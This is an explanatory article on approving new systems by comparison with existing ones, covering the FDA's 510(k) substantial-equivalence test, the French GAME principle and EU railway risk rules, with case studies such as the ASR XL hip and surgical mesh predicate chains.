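# Substantial Equivalence and the GAME Principle: Approval by Comparison in Medical Devices, European Railways and Autonomous Vehicles

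## What an equivalence argument is and where the two principles come from

An equivalence argument concludes that a new system is safe enough because it is at least as safe as a named or defined existing one, called the reference system. Safety regulators can use such an argument to decide whether a new medical device, tramway or driverless vehicle may enter service. Another way is to list what could go wrong with the product, estimate how often and how badly, and judge whether the result is tolerable. United States law bases its main route to market for medical devices on an equivalence argument, under the name "substantial equivalence". French law applies one to metros and tramways under the name GAME ("globalement au moins équivalent", globally at least equivalent), and European Union railway law has a related method.

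Regulators accept comparison because a full assessment is expensive and most new products resemble old ones. In the United States, the maker of a high-risk device must ordinarily win premarket approval from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) by submitting evidence, normally from clinical studies, that the device is safe and effective. If a similar device, called the predicate device, is already on the market, the maker may instead file a notification known as a 510(k), after its section number in the statute. If the FDA agrees that the two devices are substantially equivalent, it "clears" the new one. The Congressional Research Service (2013) described this route as much cheaper and faster than approval, and usually requiring no clinical data. In *Goodlin v. Medtronic, Inc* (1999), the Eleventh Circuit, a federal appeals court, put the average 510(k) review at 20 hours and gave 1,200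 hours for premarket approval. Both figures go back to a 1996 Supreme Court decision, *Medtronic v. Lohr*, so they describe an earlier period of review. Shapiro, in *Substantial Equivalence Premarket Review*, estimated that 98% of the devices that need any premarket review come through the 510(k).

French engineers have the same reason for comparing, since a new metro line is rarely entirely new. The STRMTG, the state technical service that oversees the safety of guided transport, publishes a guide to the French rule. *Principe GAME (Globalement au moins équivalent)* (2022) describes a typical new system as a set of subsystems already running elsewhere, some of them adapted. It accepts that project owners would rather not repeat safety demonstrations that someone has already made.

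Deciding how much resemblance should be enough is harder. FDA's *Premarket Notification Review Program*, a memorandum to its reviewers, explains that reading equivalence too narrowly delays useful devices and needlessly exposes makers to the burden of premarket approval, while reading it too broadly lets devices with new uses or new risks reach patients without adequate control.

### The argument in four premises

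Set out in full, an equivalence argument has four premises:

1. The reference system is acceptably safe, and a regulator would still accept it today.
2. The new system does the same job in the same conditions.
3. The applicant has found every difference between the two.
4. No difference lowers safety, or the applicant makes good any loss elsewhere.

From these it follows that the new system is acceptably safe too.

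The European Commission's *Implementing Regulation (EU) No 402/2013* (2013), which lays down a common method for judging railway risks, states the argument in nearly this form. A reference system must have proved acceptably safe in use and must still qualify for approval. Its functions, interfaces, and operational and environmental conditions must be similar to those of the new system. The applicant then identifies how the new system deviates from the reference system, and either shows that the new system is at least as safe or finds additional safety measures for the deviations.

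A tram door shows what each premise involves. Suppose a city has run trams for five years with doors whose rubber edge senses obstructions. If a door closes on an arm, it reopens, and the tram cannot leave. For the city's next order, the manufacturer proposes a lighter door with a faster motor and an optical sensor instead of the rubber edge. To argue by equivalence, the manufacturer must first show that the old door has a good record and would still pass current rules. The conditions of use should also be similar, with similar crowds and platforms. If the old trams had a driver watching the doors in a mirror, the new ones need a driver too, or something that does the same job.

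Next the manufacturer lists the differences. The motor and the sensor are obvious, but others are easier to overlook. An optical sensor needs cleaning, which changes the maintenance schedule, and it may miss a thin bag strap that the rubber edge would have detected. To solve the strap problem, the manufacturer can keep a rubber edge as well or add a second sensor lower down. The old door's record is evidence about the new door only after the manufacturer has dealt with the differences.

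The manufacturer does not have to calculate the risk of the old door, only to know that it is acceptable and to study the differences. If the old door has risk R and the differences change it by d₁, d₂ and so on, the new door has risk R + d₁ + d₂ + …, which is no higher than R as long as the changes add up to zero or less. An incomplete list of differences can undermine the argument because an overlooked strap is a missing term in this sum, and nothing in the rest of the calculation reveals that it is missing.

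Even this sum makes the method look better than it is, because differences interact. A sensor that reacts quickly enough for a slow door may be too slow for a fast one, even though neither the sensor nor the door's motor is unsafe by itself. The STRMTG likewise says that proving each subsystem safe does not prove a whole transport system safe, because the interfaces between subsystems, and between the system and its surroundings, differ from one city to the next.

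American and French authorities have differed most over the premise that the reference system is itself safe. On the Eleventh Circuit's account, the FDA asked only whether a new device matched an older one, "regardless of how unsafe or ineffective the grandfathered device happens to be". If that is right, the 510(k) of that period supported only the conclusion that the new device was no worse than the old. The legal blogger Bexis (2017) disputes that the description still holds, and doubts that it was true even of devices from the 1980s. The French position is clearer. STRMTG's *Principe « GAME » (Globalement Au Moins Équivalent)* (2011) forbids putting a new system into service on the basis of its equivalence to an unsatisfactory one, and the STRMTG repeated the rule in 2022.

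### Comparing designs and comparing levels of safety

"At least equivalent" can refer to designs or to levels of safety. An engineer comparing two doors could look at their parts, materials, software and operating instructions, or at how often each door injures someone or how reliably it prevents a given accident. One small change can make two nearly identical designs differ in safety, as with the bag strap, and very different designs can be equally safe. For example, a metro might protect passengers from the track with platform doors or with staff on the platform, and comparing the designs would do little to show which protects them better.

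According to the STRMTG, the French decree's requirement concerns levels of safety, and comparing the systems themselves is only part of meeting it. A designer may therefore depart a long way from existing practice and still comply. The difference-based approach ("approche par écarts"), in which the applicant lists every difference from a reference system, is one of several means of proof.

The American test concerns both the level of safety and the design. As Shapiro describes it, the FDA asks whether a device with the same intended use is at least as safe and effective as its predicate despite technological differences. The new device must also not raise different questions of safety or effectiveness, which limits how far its design may depart from the predicate's, whatever the evidence shows about its level of safety.

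In practice the two comparisons need different evidence. Comparing safety levels means measuring them, and serious accidents in a well-run metro are too rare to give a precise rate for a new line before it opens. The STRMTG considers a purely numerical proof inappropriate for a whole transport system, because too many factors affect the result, though it allows that numbers may suit a single function. So applicants often establish the safety level by showing that the new system's design is close to one with a good record and that they have dealt with the differences. This works when the designs are close, but the more they differ, the more separate analysis the differences need, until the comparison saves almost no work.

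### Judging a system without a reference

Regulators also use other criteria, and most combine several. The simplest is compliance with a standard. Under the European Commission's railway regulation, a risk counts as acceptable and needs no further analysis once a recognised and relevant code of practice covers the hazard. The STRMTG's model table for applicants gives the example of a tram door, whose detection of obstructions passes because the door conforms to the European standard EN 14752. The column for a reference system lists the standard's number rather than an older door.

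A standard records what engineers have learned from many earlier systems, and it spares the applicant the search for one suitable reference. Kessler and Phillips (2010), in *Public Health Effectiveness of the FDA 510(k) Clearance Process*, attribute the present form of the American programme partly to a lack of standards. The FDA could not develop mandatory performance standards for its middle class of devices, so it relied heavily on comparison with a predicate. They contrast this with European device law at the time, which required every product to meet a set of essential principles by itself, regardless of what was already on sale.

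Risk can also be judged against a fixed numerical target. The European Commission set two for electronic and programmable railway equipment. If the failure of a function could lead directly to a catastrophic accident, the designer need not reduce the risk further after showing that the failure occurs at most once in a billion operating hours (10⁻⁹ per hour). If the likely result is an accident that kills at least one person but affects very few, the figure is once in ten million hours (10⁻⁷ per hour). Such a target needs no reference system and does not change if older equipment is poor. But no trial before entry into service could confirm such a rate by observation. A fleet of 1,000 vehicles, each running 5,000 hours a year, would take 200 years to accumulate a billion hours. The designer instead has to calculate the figure from the failure rates of components and the structure of the system.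 The regulation therefore confines the targets to the failures of particular functions and bars their use as an overall target for a national railway.

ALARP stands for reducing risk until it is "as low as reasonably practicable". Some risks are too great to accept and some are too small to need further action. For risks in between, the operator must consider further safety measures, and van Veen (2014), in *Is it safe enough?*, gives the usual limit that the cost of a measure should not outweigh its safety benefit. ALARP and equivalence can give opposite answers. Suppose that a new tram door is exactly as safe as the old one, and that a cheap extra sensor would halve the remaining injuries. ALARP calls for the sensor, although the equivalence argument is complete without it. If matching the old door's record on one obscure hazard would be very expensive, ALARP may excuse the shortfall, but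 equivalence does not unless the manufacturer offsets it with a safety gain elsewhere.

An equivalence argument preserves the existing level of safety but gives no reason in itself to improve on it. Whether that is a fault depends on how safe the existing system is. The standard is demanding for European railways, which are already safe, but it may require almost nothing of a type of medical device that nobody ever assessed properly.

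### Where the two principles come from

Substantial equivalence entered American law with the Medical Device Amendments, which took effect on 28 May 1976. Congress divided devices into three classes according to the control they needed, and placed every new device in the strictest class unless the FDA reclassified it or found it substantially equivalent to one in a lower class. Thousands of products were already on sale. Kessler and Phillips describe how sixteen expert panels sorted them into generic types, which resulted in more than 1,700 classification regulations. These older products became the first predicates because there was nothing else to compare new devices with.

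The new procedure served fairness as well as safety. According to the FDA memorandum, one danger of too strict a test was that newcomers making old kinds of device would lose "marketing equity" with the firms already selling them. Kessler and Phillips write that the 510(k) began chiefly as a way to sort new devices into classes. By 2010 it had produced over 300,000 clearances, and comparison with a device from before 1976 had become unusual. "Substantial equivalence" has since also become the name of a test for genetically modified food, in which regulators compare a new food with its conventional counterpart.

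The French principle started with a decree of 9 May 2003 on the safety of guided public transport. It required every new system, and every modification of an existing one, to have an overall level of safety for passengers, operating staff and third parties at least equivalent to the existing level or to that of systems providing comparable services. Its successor, the French government's *Décret n° 2017-440 du 30 mars 2017* (2017), kept the rule but tightened it by requiring the comparison to take account of changes in accepted good practice, such as standards and technical guides, and of operating feedback (the reference system's record in service). An old tramway with outdated equipment therefore no longer sets the standard just because it is in service.

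In the United States, a manufacturer may choose to show equivalence to avoid a more demanding procedure. In France, every project must show it, including modifications too small to need the state's authorisation, and comparison with a particular system is only one way to do so. The STRMTG describes the purpose as non-regression, meaning that safety must not fall below a level already reached.

Railway engineers also know the idea by an older French name, GAMAB ("globalement au moins aussi bon", globally at least as good). *Different types of risk analysis* (2018), a blog post on safety-critical systems, defines it as offering a level of risk at least as good as that of an equivalent existing system. The trade journal Global Railway Review uses the name for the comparison with a reference system in the European Union's method. *Machine Learning in Certified Systems* (Delseny, Gabreau and colleagues,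 2021) notes that France applied the principle before the European method existed.

Driverless road vehicles came into the French scheme late. When the transport ministry was redrafting the 2003 decree, its directorate for infrastructure and transport told the tramway sector that the new text would leave them out. DGITM_PLACEHOLDER

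## How the US FDA decides that a device is substantially equivalent

FDA reviewers decide a 510(k) by working through a fixed series of questions about the new device and its predicate. Some answers end the comparison, and others lead the reviewers to require data. Whether a manufacturer has to submit a 510(k) depends on the device's risk class.

### Three classes and three routes

Class I devices, such as elastic bandages, need only the general controls that apply to every device. Makers must register their factories, keep records, report problems and follow good manufacturing practice. Most Class I devices may go on sale without any review. Class II devices, such as powered wheelchairs, also need special controls, which can include performance standards, patient registries or surveillance after sale. Class III devices, such as replacement heart valves, support life, are very important to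 health or may pose an unreasonable risk, and there is too little information to conclude that general and special controls would give reasonable assurance of their safety and effectiveness.

A class II device usually reaches the market through a 510(k), and a class III device through premarket approval. Every new device starts in class III, so a low-risk device could need premarket approval merely because nothing like it was on sale. To avoid this, the maker can file a De Novo request, which asks the FDA to place the device in class I or II, arguing that general or special controls are enough even though it has no predicate. Since 2012, makers have been able to file this request without first filing a 510(k) that the FDA had to refuse. Once the FDA grants a De Novo request, the device can serve as a predicate for later ones.

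A 510(k) decision therefore determines a device's class as well as whether it can enter the market. The FDA's *The 510(k) Program* (2014), which replaced the 1986 memorandum to reviewers, explains that a substantially equivalent device goes into the same class as its predicate and must meet the same requirements. A device that is not substantially equivalent goes into class III. The guidance also notes an exception, in place since the system began, that lets some class III types already on sale before 28 May 1976 go through the 510(k) until the FDA orders premarket approval for them.

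The consultancy Emergo by UL counted 3,238 clearances through the 510(k) process in 2025, compared with 27 De Novo grants and 41 original premarket approvals. Clearances made up about 98% of the total, the same share Shapiro estimated in 2014. The FDA has now authorised more than 1,300 devices that use artificial intelligence.

The submission counts in the table below come from FDA's *Medical Device User Fee Amendments FY2028-2032 (MDUFA VI)*, except the count for premarket approval. That count and the review times come from FDA's *Quarterly Update on Medical Device Performance Goals* (2026). The fees come from FDA's *Medical Device User Fee Amendments (MDUFA)*. Each fiscal year begins in October of the previous calendar year.

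| Route | Submissions, fiscal year 2025 | Standard fee, fiscal year 2027 | Average days to a decision, fiscal year 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 510(k) | 4,151 | $28,653 | 144 |
| De Novo | 69 | $191,020 | about 246 |
| Premarket approval | 88 (with major supplements) | $636,732 | 320 |

Small businesses pay a quarter of these fees, and about half of the makers that filed a 510(k) in fiscal year 2025 qualified for the lower rate. The FDA expects the fees for all three routes to fall in fiscal year 2028. The De Novo time is the average for 52 requests handled by five of the FDA's eight device review offices, which granted 22 of them. The premarket approval time leaves out the few applications that went to an advisory panel, which took longer.

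A 510(k) took 144 days, of which the FDA had the file for 75 and waited for the maker for 69. FDA's *Performance Report to Congress Medical Device User Fee Amendments FY 2025* records that the agency and industry missed their shared goal for total time on that year's 510(k)s. Premarket approval took a little over twice as long, a much smaller gap than in the review hours that courts have quoted, though calendar days and working hours measure different things. Much of what a maker saves with a 510(k) comes from not having to run clinical studies before filing.

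When the FDA reaches a decision on a 510(k) submission, it nearly always finds the device substantially equivalent. For fiscal year 2024, it did so for 2,886 of 3,027 devices, or 95%. Makers withdrew another 230 submissions, and the FDA deleted 195 from its files. Of the submissions the FDA accepted for review that year, 83% ended in clearance.

### The questions in order

Congress wrote the test into section 513(i) of the Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act in 1990, codifying what reviewers already did. Where the technology differs from the predicate's, the maker has to show that the device is "as safe and effective" as a legally marketed one. The FDA has turned the whole test into a flowchart:

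| Question | If yes | If no |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Is the predicate legally marketed? | Go on | Not equivalent |
| 2. Do the devices have the same intended use? | Go on | Not equivalent |
| 3. Do they have the same technological characteristics? | Equivalent | Go on |
| 4. Do the differences raise different questions of safety and effectiveness? | Not equivalent | Go on |
| 5a. Are the methods for testing the differences acceptable? | Go on | Not equivalent |
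| 5b. Do the data demonstrate equivalence? | Equivalent | Not equivalent |

A device qualifies as a predicate if it was lawfully on sale before 28 May 1976 and does not need premarket approval, if the FDA has moved it out of class III, or if the FDA has already found it substantially equivalent to another device. It stops qualifying if the FDA takes it off the market or a court finds it misbranded or adulterated, but not if its maker recalls it voluntarily. The predicate can be old, and the maker of the new device does not have to show that the predicate has a good record. The FDA relies in part on its own earlier finding that there is reasonable assurance of the predicate's safety and effectiveness. The comparison therefore assumes that the predicate is safe, and the next section examines how well that assumption holds after a long series of clearances.

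The FDA distinguishes a device's intended use, which is its general purpose, from its indications for use, which name the disease and the patients it is for. For a scalpel meant to cut tissue, the two are the same, but a scalpel meant to remove one type of cancerous cell has narrower indications. Reviewers read both from the proposed labelling. A new device's indications may differ from the predicate's as long as they stay within the predicate's intended use.

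A new indication goes beyond the predicate's intended use when it raises a safety or effectiveness issue that the predicate did not raise, or makes a known one significantly worse. The FDA gives the example of a surgical device that destroys small areas of heart tissue, which its maker wants to sell as a treatment for atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat. The technology is similar and the maker has clinical results, but the new treatment needs long, maze-like lines of destroyed tissue. This brings a greater risk of blocking the heart's signals, and only a study of patients' outcomes could show that the treatment works. The FDA treats this as a new intended use because the predicate is no longer an adequate "proxy" for an independent judgement, and it requires premarket approval or an equivalent application.

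Reviewers look harder at some changes of indication, such as a move from adults to children, from hospital to home, or from diagnosis to screening. Screening is a concern because a positive result is less reliable when few of the people tested are ill. Suppose a test detects 90% of cases and wrongly flags 10% of healthy people. In a clinic where 500 of 1,000 patients are ill, it flags 450 ill people and 50 healthy ones, so 90% of its positive results are correct. If a health service screens 1,000 people of whom 10 are ill, the test flags 9 ill people and 99 healthy ones, so about 8% of its positive results are correct. The predicate's record in the clinic is therefore weak evidence of how the device will perform in screening. Refusals on this ground are uncommon, making up about 10% of findings that a device is not equivalent.

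**The technology.** The maker describes the materials, design, energy source and other features of both devices, including software, and the FDA recommends comparing them in a table. If reviewers see no significant difference, they can find the device equivalent at this point. This comparison works like the difference list in the tram door example and has the same weakness, although reviewers can check the maker's description of the predicate against the FDA's own files.

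**Different questions.** Where the technology differs, reviewers ask whether it raises a significant safety or effectiveness concern that did not apply to the predicate. One of the FDA's examples is a biological indicator, a batch of bacterial spores that hospital staff put through a steriliser to check that it kills them. The predicate uses natural spores, and any that survive produce a colour change or a glow. The new product uses engineered spores, which glow only if they carry a plasmid, a small loop of added DNA. A spore could survive with too little of the plasmid to glow, and staff would mistake a contaminated load for a sterile one. That concern did not apply to the natural spores, so the FDA would find the new indicator not equivalent.

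Reviewers settle this point before they weigh any performance data. In another of the FDA's examples, a maker replaces a mechanical tool for dissecting embryos with a laser. The laser's heat raises a new concern, so the comparison ends there, even if the maker could prove that embryos fare better with it. The maker would have to present that proof in a De Novo request or an application for premarket approval. This rule is the main reason a 510(k) cannot be a pure comparison of safety levels, although the FDA rarely refuses a device because of it.

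If the differences raise only familiar questions, reviewers check whether the maker's test methods are sound, and then whether the results show equivalence. A maker whose data fall short can file a new 510(k) with better data. But if the device lacks a predicate, has a new intended use or raises different questions, more data will not help, and the maker needs one of the other two routes.

### Which predicates a maker may combine

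A maker may name several predicates, though the FDA prefers one and asks the maker to identify a primary predicate if there are more. A maker may not use a "split predicate", which takes the intended use from one device and the technology from another device with a different use. For example, a company that wants to sell a laser for treating glaucoma cannot cite a glaucoma drainage tube for the use and a tattoo-removal laser for the technology. Each device would match the new laser in one respect, but neither would provide evidence about what a laser does inside an eye.

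The FDA accepts combinations of predicates within one intended use. In its examples, a new dialysis catheter takes the design of its external part from one cleared catheter and its tip from another that does the same job. For a bone plate that treats fractures in the middle and at the ends of long bones, the manufacturer can cite one plate for each location. For a monitor that measures several vital signs, it can cite a predicate for each measurement, provided that the measurements do not interfere with one another. The STRMTG raises the same concern about the subsystems of a metro.

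The FDA also allows "reference devices", a narrower term than the reference system of an equivalence argument. A reference device is a legally marketed product from which the maker of a new device may take a test method or a standard value, but only after the comparison with the predicate has passed question 4.

### How much evidence the FDA asks for

By law the FDA may request only the minimum information that would support a finding of equivalence. Reviewers therefore start with the description of the device and consider more evidence only as needed. They look first at bench tests, for example of fatigue, sterility or software, then at animal and biocompatibility studies, and finally at clinical data if the other evidence is not enough. Very few 510(k)s are decided on the description alone. In 2014 the FDA said that under 10% of the submissions to its Office of Device Evaluation, which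 then handled most types of device, needed clinical data.

The FDA is more likely to ask for clinical data when bench tests cannot reproduce how doctors use a device or how similar devices have failed. This can also apply to software. If a maker changes how the software in a glucose meter or pulse oximeter analyses measurements from the patient's body, the FDA may ask for tests on patients to show that the new version performs like the old one.

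FDA's *Benefit-Risk Factors to Consider When Determining Substantial Equivalence in Premarket Notifications* (2018), which covers devices whose technology differs from the predicate's, has reviewers consider benefits and risks together. Such a device may therefore be found "as safe and effective" as its predicate despite one somewhat higher risk, if its benefits are also greater. This resembles the offsetting that the French principle allows across a whole transport system.

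Three variants shorten the traditional 510(k):

- In an abbreviated 510(k), the maker relies on FDA guidance, special controls or consensus standards. Innolitics, a consultancy that republishes the FDA's guidance, notes that such a file typically declares conformity to a standard that the FDA recognises. This spares the maker from justifying its own test methods, and the reviewers from judging them.
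- A special 510(k) is for a maker changing its own cleared device, where established methods can test the change. The maker submits summaries of its results, and the FDA aims to decide within 30 days instead of 90.
- The performance-based pathway, which the FDA opened in 2019, covers certain well-understood types of device, such as conventional urinary catheters. The maker still names a predicate, but shows that the device meets performance criteria published by the FDA and does not have to test it side by side with the predicate.

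None of the three reduces the application fee, because the FDA charges the same amount for every kind of 510(k). In the performance-based pathway, the maker compares its device with a published level of performance, so a weak predicate no longer lowers the standard the new device must meet.

### Two devices through every step

The FDA illustrates the sequence with an imaginary knee implant that has a new coating, X. Knee implants with coatings A, B and C are already on the market, as is a hip implant with coating X. The manufacturer names the knee implant with coating A as its predicate.

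The predicate is legally marketed and has the same intended use as the new implant, so the new implant passes the first two questions. If the predicate had no coating, the second answer might be different, because a coated implant can attach to the bone differently. Coating X has a different chemical profile from coating A, so the technology is not the same. Reviewers then consider whether the body may react badly to a coating and whether the coating may affect how firmly the implant holds. Both concerns also apply to coating A, so coating X raises no different questions. The manufacturer may use the hip implant as a reference device and apply the methods that characterised its coating, after explaining why they suit a knee. If the methods are sound and the results show equivalence, the FDA clears the implant.

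The fourth answer depends on how broadly reviewers phrase the question. For the coating, they ask whether the material is biocompatible, which any coating must be. For the embryo laser, they ask what heat does to the embryo, a question that doesn't apply to a blade. If they asked more generally whether the tool damages the embryo, the same question would apply to both the laser and the blade, and the review could move on to the data. Section 513(i) does not specify how general the question should be, so much depends on the reviewers' judgement.

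The same steps apply to software that learns from data. Suppose the FDA has cleared a program that detects suspected bleeding in head scans and moves those scans to the top of the radiologist's queue. A competitor develops a neural network for the same purpose and names the cleared program as its predicate. The predicate is legally marketed and the use is the same. If the competitor instead claimed that its program could rule out bleeding without a radiologist looking at the scan, the FDA would probably see a new intended use, because a radiologist would no longer read the scans in which the program missed a bleed.

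The competitor's program uses a different algorithm, so the technology differs. The main concerns are how many bleeds the program misses, how often it raises false alarms, and whether it does worse on some scanners or patients. These concerns also apply to the older program, so the competitor can go on to the data. In the FDA's glucose meter example, the maker compares both the new meter and the predicate with an accurate laboratory instrument, then compares the two sets of errors. Testing the new meter directly against the predicate would not be enough, since a meter that repeated the predicate's mistakes would agree with it perfectly. For the scans, a panel of radiologists could take the place of the laboratory instrument.

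Suppose the cleared program found 93 of 100 known bleeds and the new one finds 90. With 100 cases, the new program's true detection rate could plausibly be anything from about 83% to 94%. The two programs could be equally good, or the new one could miss 17 bleeds in every 100 where the old one missed seven. The statute sets no figure for how large a shortfall the test must rule out, so someone has to choose one before the result can count as equivalence. Ruling out a small shortfall takes thousands of scans, but allowing a larger one lets a slightly worse program through as equivalent.

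### What clearance does not assert

The Supreme Court considered what clearance means in *Medtronic v. Lohr* (1996). Lora Lohr's pacemaker failed in 1990, and she needed emergency surgery. Her doctor thought the likely cause was a defect in the lead, the wire that connects the pacemaker to the heart. The FDA had cleared the lead in 1982 as substantially equivalent to devices sold before the 1976 law, and had told Medtronic not to take this as an endorsement of the lead's safety. When Lohr sued under Florida law, Medtronic argued that federal law barred her claims because it forbids states to add their own device requirements to the federal ones.

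The Court let the suit go ahead. It agreed with the lower court that the 510(k) process is "focused on equivalence, not safety". The FDA had only let Medtronic sell a lead equivalent to what was already on the market, without ever requiring it to take a particular form. There was therefore no federal design requirement for Florida's law on defective design to contradict.

*Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008) concerned a catheter with premarket approval that burst during an operation on Charles Riegel's coronary artery. The Court held that federal law barred the main claims. In premarket approval, the FDA reviews the safety of the individual device, and the maker must then build it with almost no deviation from the approved specifications. Those specifications count as federal requirements, and a jury that found the design defective would be adding to them. The Court described premarket approval as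 "focused on safety, not equivalence", reversing the wording it had used for substantial equivalence. Claims that a maker broke the FDA's requirements can still go ahead.

The phrase from *Lohr* describes a clearance from 1982, eight years before Congress enacted section 513(i). Under that section, a maker whose device differs technologically from its predicate must show that it is as safe and effective as a device on the market, and the FDA maintains that safety and effectiveness underlie every finding of equivalence. Bexis is therefore partly right to object that the old description no longer fits. But the FDA still compares the device with its predicate, and a 510(k) review does not reexamine whether the predicate is safe.

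Clearance also does not mean that anyone has tried the device on patients. Under FDA regulations, a device is misbranded if its maker presents clearance as official approval.

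## What happens when equivalence is passed along a chain of devices

Once the FDA has cleared a device, another maker can name it as the predicate for a new device, and a third maker can then name that new device as a predicate. The resulting predicate chain may go back to a product that was on sale before 28 May 1976 and that no regulator ever assessed. A reviewer compares the newest device with its immediate predicate and has no duty to compare it with the first device in the chain.

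### How small differences add up

Suppose, using invented numbers, that a new device can be up to 2% riskier than its predicate without any practical test detecting the difference, and that every generation adds the full 2%. After 20 generations the risk is 1.02²⁰, or about 1.49 times the original, even though every maker passed the test honestly. If each generation added 5%, the risk would be about 2.65 times the original. A direct comparison of the first and last devices could reveal a gap of that size, but no step of the 510(k) process requires one.

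Risk need not rise with every device in a real chain. If ten of the twenty devices were 2% safer than their predicates instead of 2% riskier, the risk would end almost where it started, and makers have commercial reasons to improve their products. The calculation gives the largest increase in risk that the test would tolerate, not a forecast. A possible remedy is to hold every generation to the same benchmark. In the FDA's performance-based pathway, the published criteria stay the same for each new device, so the allowance applies once instead of twenty times.

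Designs and uses can drift too, which critics call "predicate creep". *Identification of predicate creep under the 510(k) process*, a case study of a surgical robot, reviews earlier criticism that attributes this drift to loose terms. According to this criticism, applicants have interpreted "intended use" and "indications for use" generously and reviewers have applied the terms inconsistently, so over time the FDA has cleared heavily altered and even novel devices as equivalent to established ones.

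### The ASR hip

A hip replacement has a ball, called the head, that turns in a cup fixed to the pelvis. In a metal-on-metal hip, both surfaces are metal. Surgeons hoped this design would wear more slowly and that large heads would slip out of the cup less often. They implanted more than a million such joints worldwide, according to *Predictive factors affecting long-term survivorship of ASR metal-on-metal total hip arthroplasty*. One model was the ASR XL, made by DePuy, a subsidiary of Johnson & Johnson.

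Metal-on-metal hips were among the older class III device types that could still be cleared through the 510(k) process, and the FDA cleared one of them, the ASR XL, in July 2008 without a clinical study. *The 510(k) Ancestry of a Metal-on-Metal Hip Implant* (Ardaugh, Graves and Redberg, 2013) used FDA records to trace the ASR XL's ancestry through 95 devices and more than five decades.

The clearance concerned three features, and no predicate had all of them:

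- The cup had a porous surface for bone to grow into. Most of the predicates for this feature were not metal-on-metal hips, and their designs differed substantially from the ASR XL's.
- Both joint surfaces were metal. The predicates here formed a much smaller group, some with poor clinical results, and their claim to equivalence went back to three hips from before 1976, the McKee–Farrar, the Ring and the Sivash. All three had gone out of use long before 2008 because patients needed repeat operations far more often than with other hips.
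- The head was unusually large, at 57 to 63 mm. Some of the predicates for this came from partial hip replacements, in which a metal head moves against the patient's own cartilage and there is no metal cup.

The original Metasul, a metal-on-metal hip then in use, had good clinical evidence behind it. But its heads measured 32 mm or less, and its cup had a layer of polyethylene between the metal shell and the metal lining. Its record therefore provided little evidence of how a large head would perform in a solid metal cup.

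Ardaugh and colleagues call this "split predicates", a term they use more broadly than the FDA does. The FDA lets a maker combine features from several devices with the same intended use. The large heads are hard to justify even under that rule, because a partial hip replacement is a different operation. The case shows why comparing each feature separately can fail. Each of the three features had some kind of precedent, but none showed how they would behave together in one patient.

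The evidence came from joint registries, which record hip replacements and any later operations to replace the implant, called revisions. In September 2008, two months after the US clearance, the Australian registry reported that surgeons were revising the ASR XL at a high rate. In its data, the risk of revision between nine months and one year was 2.62 times that of other conventional total hips, adjusted for age and sex (95% confidence interval 1.67 to 4.11), and the gap widened with time. In 2010 the registry for England and Wales reported that about 13% of ASR XL hips needed revision within five years, more than four times the rate for all hip replacements. DePuy withdrew the product in Australia in 2009, citing "declining demand", and worldwide in 2010.

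There had been earlier warnings about a related product, a version of the ASR that resurfaces the joint. *Framing the failure of medical implants*, a study of British media coverage, dates the Australian registry's first reports of high revision rates to 2007, four years after DePuy introduced that version. As the two metal surfaces wore, they shed tiny particles, and patients developed unexplained pain and raised levels of metal in their blood. *The 10-year outcomes of the ASR XL Acetabular System* (Jin, Ran and colleagues, 2019) followed 74 patients in China for an average of just over seven years, during which surgeons revised 18 of the hips (24.3%).

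Ardaugh and colleagues think that a clinical trial might have revealed the problem, and a larger trial could have done so sooner. If 1% of ordinary hips need revision in the first year, against 2.6% of ASR hips, a trial would need about 1,100 patients in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. With the five-year rates of roughly 3% and 13%, about 110 patients in each group would be enough, but the result would take five years. A registry reaches large numbers sooner because it covers ordinary practice, though only after patients have received the implant. Ardaugh and colleagues also saw value in an FDA-backed registry.

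On 6 May 2011, after the withdrawal, the FDA ordered makers of metal-on-metal hips to study their products in patients, as described in Pew Charitable Trusts' *Delays and Difficulties in Assessing Metal-on-Metal Hip Implants* (2012).

### Surgical mesh

A chain of equivalence can branch, as it did with surgical mesh, usually a synthetic sheet that reinforces weak tissue. *The regulatory ancestral network of surgical meshes* identified 11 meshes that each had more than 100 descendants. Mersilene, on sale before 1976, had 183. Two meshes that the FDA cleared in 1992 had 167 and 162.

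The public evidence for these 11 meshes is thin. Two date from before 1976, so the FDA's website has no information about their safety or effectiveness. For six others, the summary that the law requires is missing from the FDA's database. The summaries of the remaining three mention bench tests but give no details or results, and they include no clinical data. The FDA may have unpublished test results, so a missing summary does not prove that the maker did no tests. But a company that names one of these meshes as its predicate may have no way to check what the earlier finding of safety was based on. A weakness in the original mesh could pass to more than 100 products.

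### Devices whose predicates makers had recalled

A device can remain a valid predicate after its maker voluntarily recalls it. The FDA grades recalls by how much harm the fault could do, from class I, which indicates a high probability of serious harm or death, to class III, the least serious. Device classes are numbered in the opposite order.

*Use of Recalled Devices in New Device Authorizations* (JAMA, 2023) examined 156 devices that were cleared through the 510(k) pathway and had class I recalls from 2017 to 2021. The study traced predicates for 127 of them, according to Fierce Biotech's *A loophole in the FDA 510(k) clearance program grows family trees*. MedTech Dive reported that 56 of those 127 devices, or 44%, had predicates with a class I recall of their own. Devices with recalled predicates had 6.4 times the risk of a class I recall compared with matched controls (95% confidence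 interval 3.59 to 11.40).

The ratio is large, but it does not prove that the predicates passed on their faults. Some kinds of device fail more often than others, and a manufacturer with poor quality control may have to recall both its old product and its new one. Still, a predicate's recall history is public and easy to check, and on these figures it is a useful warning. César Caraballo, one of the researchers, told Yale Daily News (2023) that they had looked back only one generation, so the study does not measure what happens further along a chain.

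A larger study in the same issue of JAMA examined 35,176 devices that the FDA cleared between 2003 and 2018. Of these, 4,007, or about 11%, had class I or II recalls. Among the recalled devices, 6.1% had cited a predicate that was itself recalled, according to RAPS (2023), a professional society for regulatory specialists. That is far below 44%, but this study also included many less serious recalls. Devices whose predicates had three or more ongoing recalls were 81.2% more likely than average to be recalled.

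The larger study also found that devices with older predicates were less likely to be recalled, which suggests that age alone does not make a predicate dangerous. One possible explanation is that a product still worth copying after many years has usually worked well in use. The hips in the ASR XL's predicate chain were also old, but surgeons had stopped using them.

### Whether to replace the process

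In 2011 the Institute of Medicine, which advises the US government on health, reviewed the 35-year-old 510(k) process and recommended phasing it out. It argued that even careful comparison with predicates cannot show that a new device is safe and effective if nobody has established that the predicates are. It wanted a framework that would assess safety and effectiveness before sale and keep checking them afterwards.

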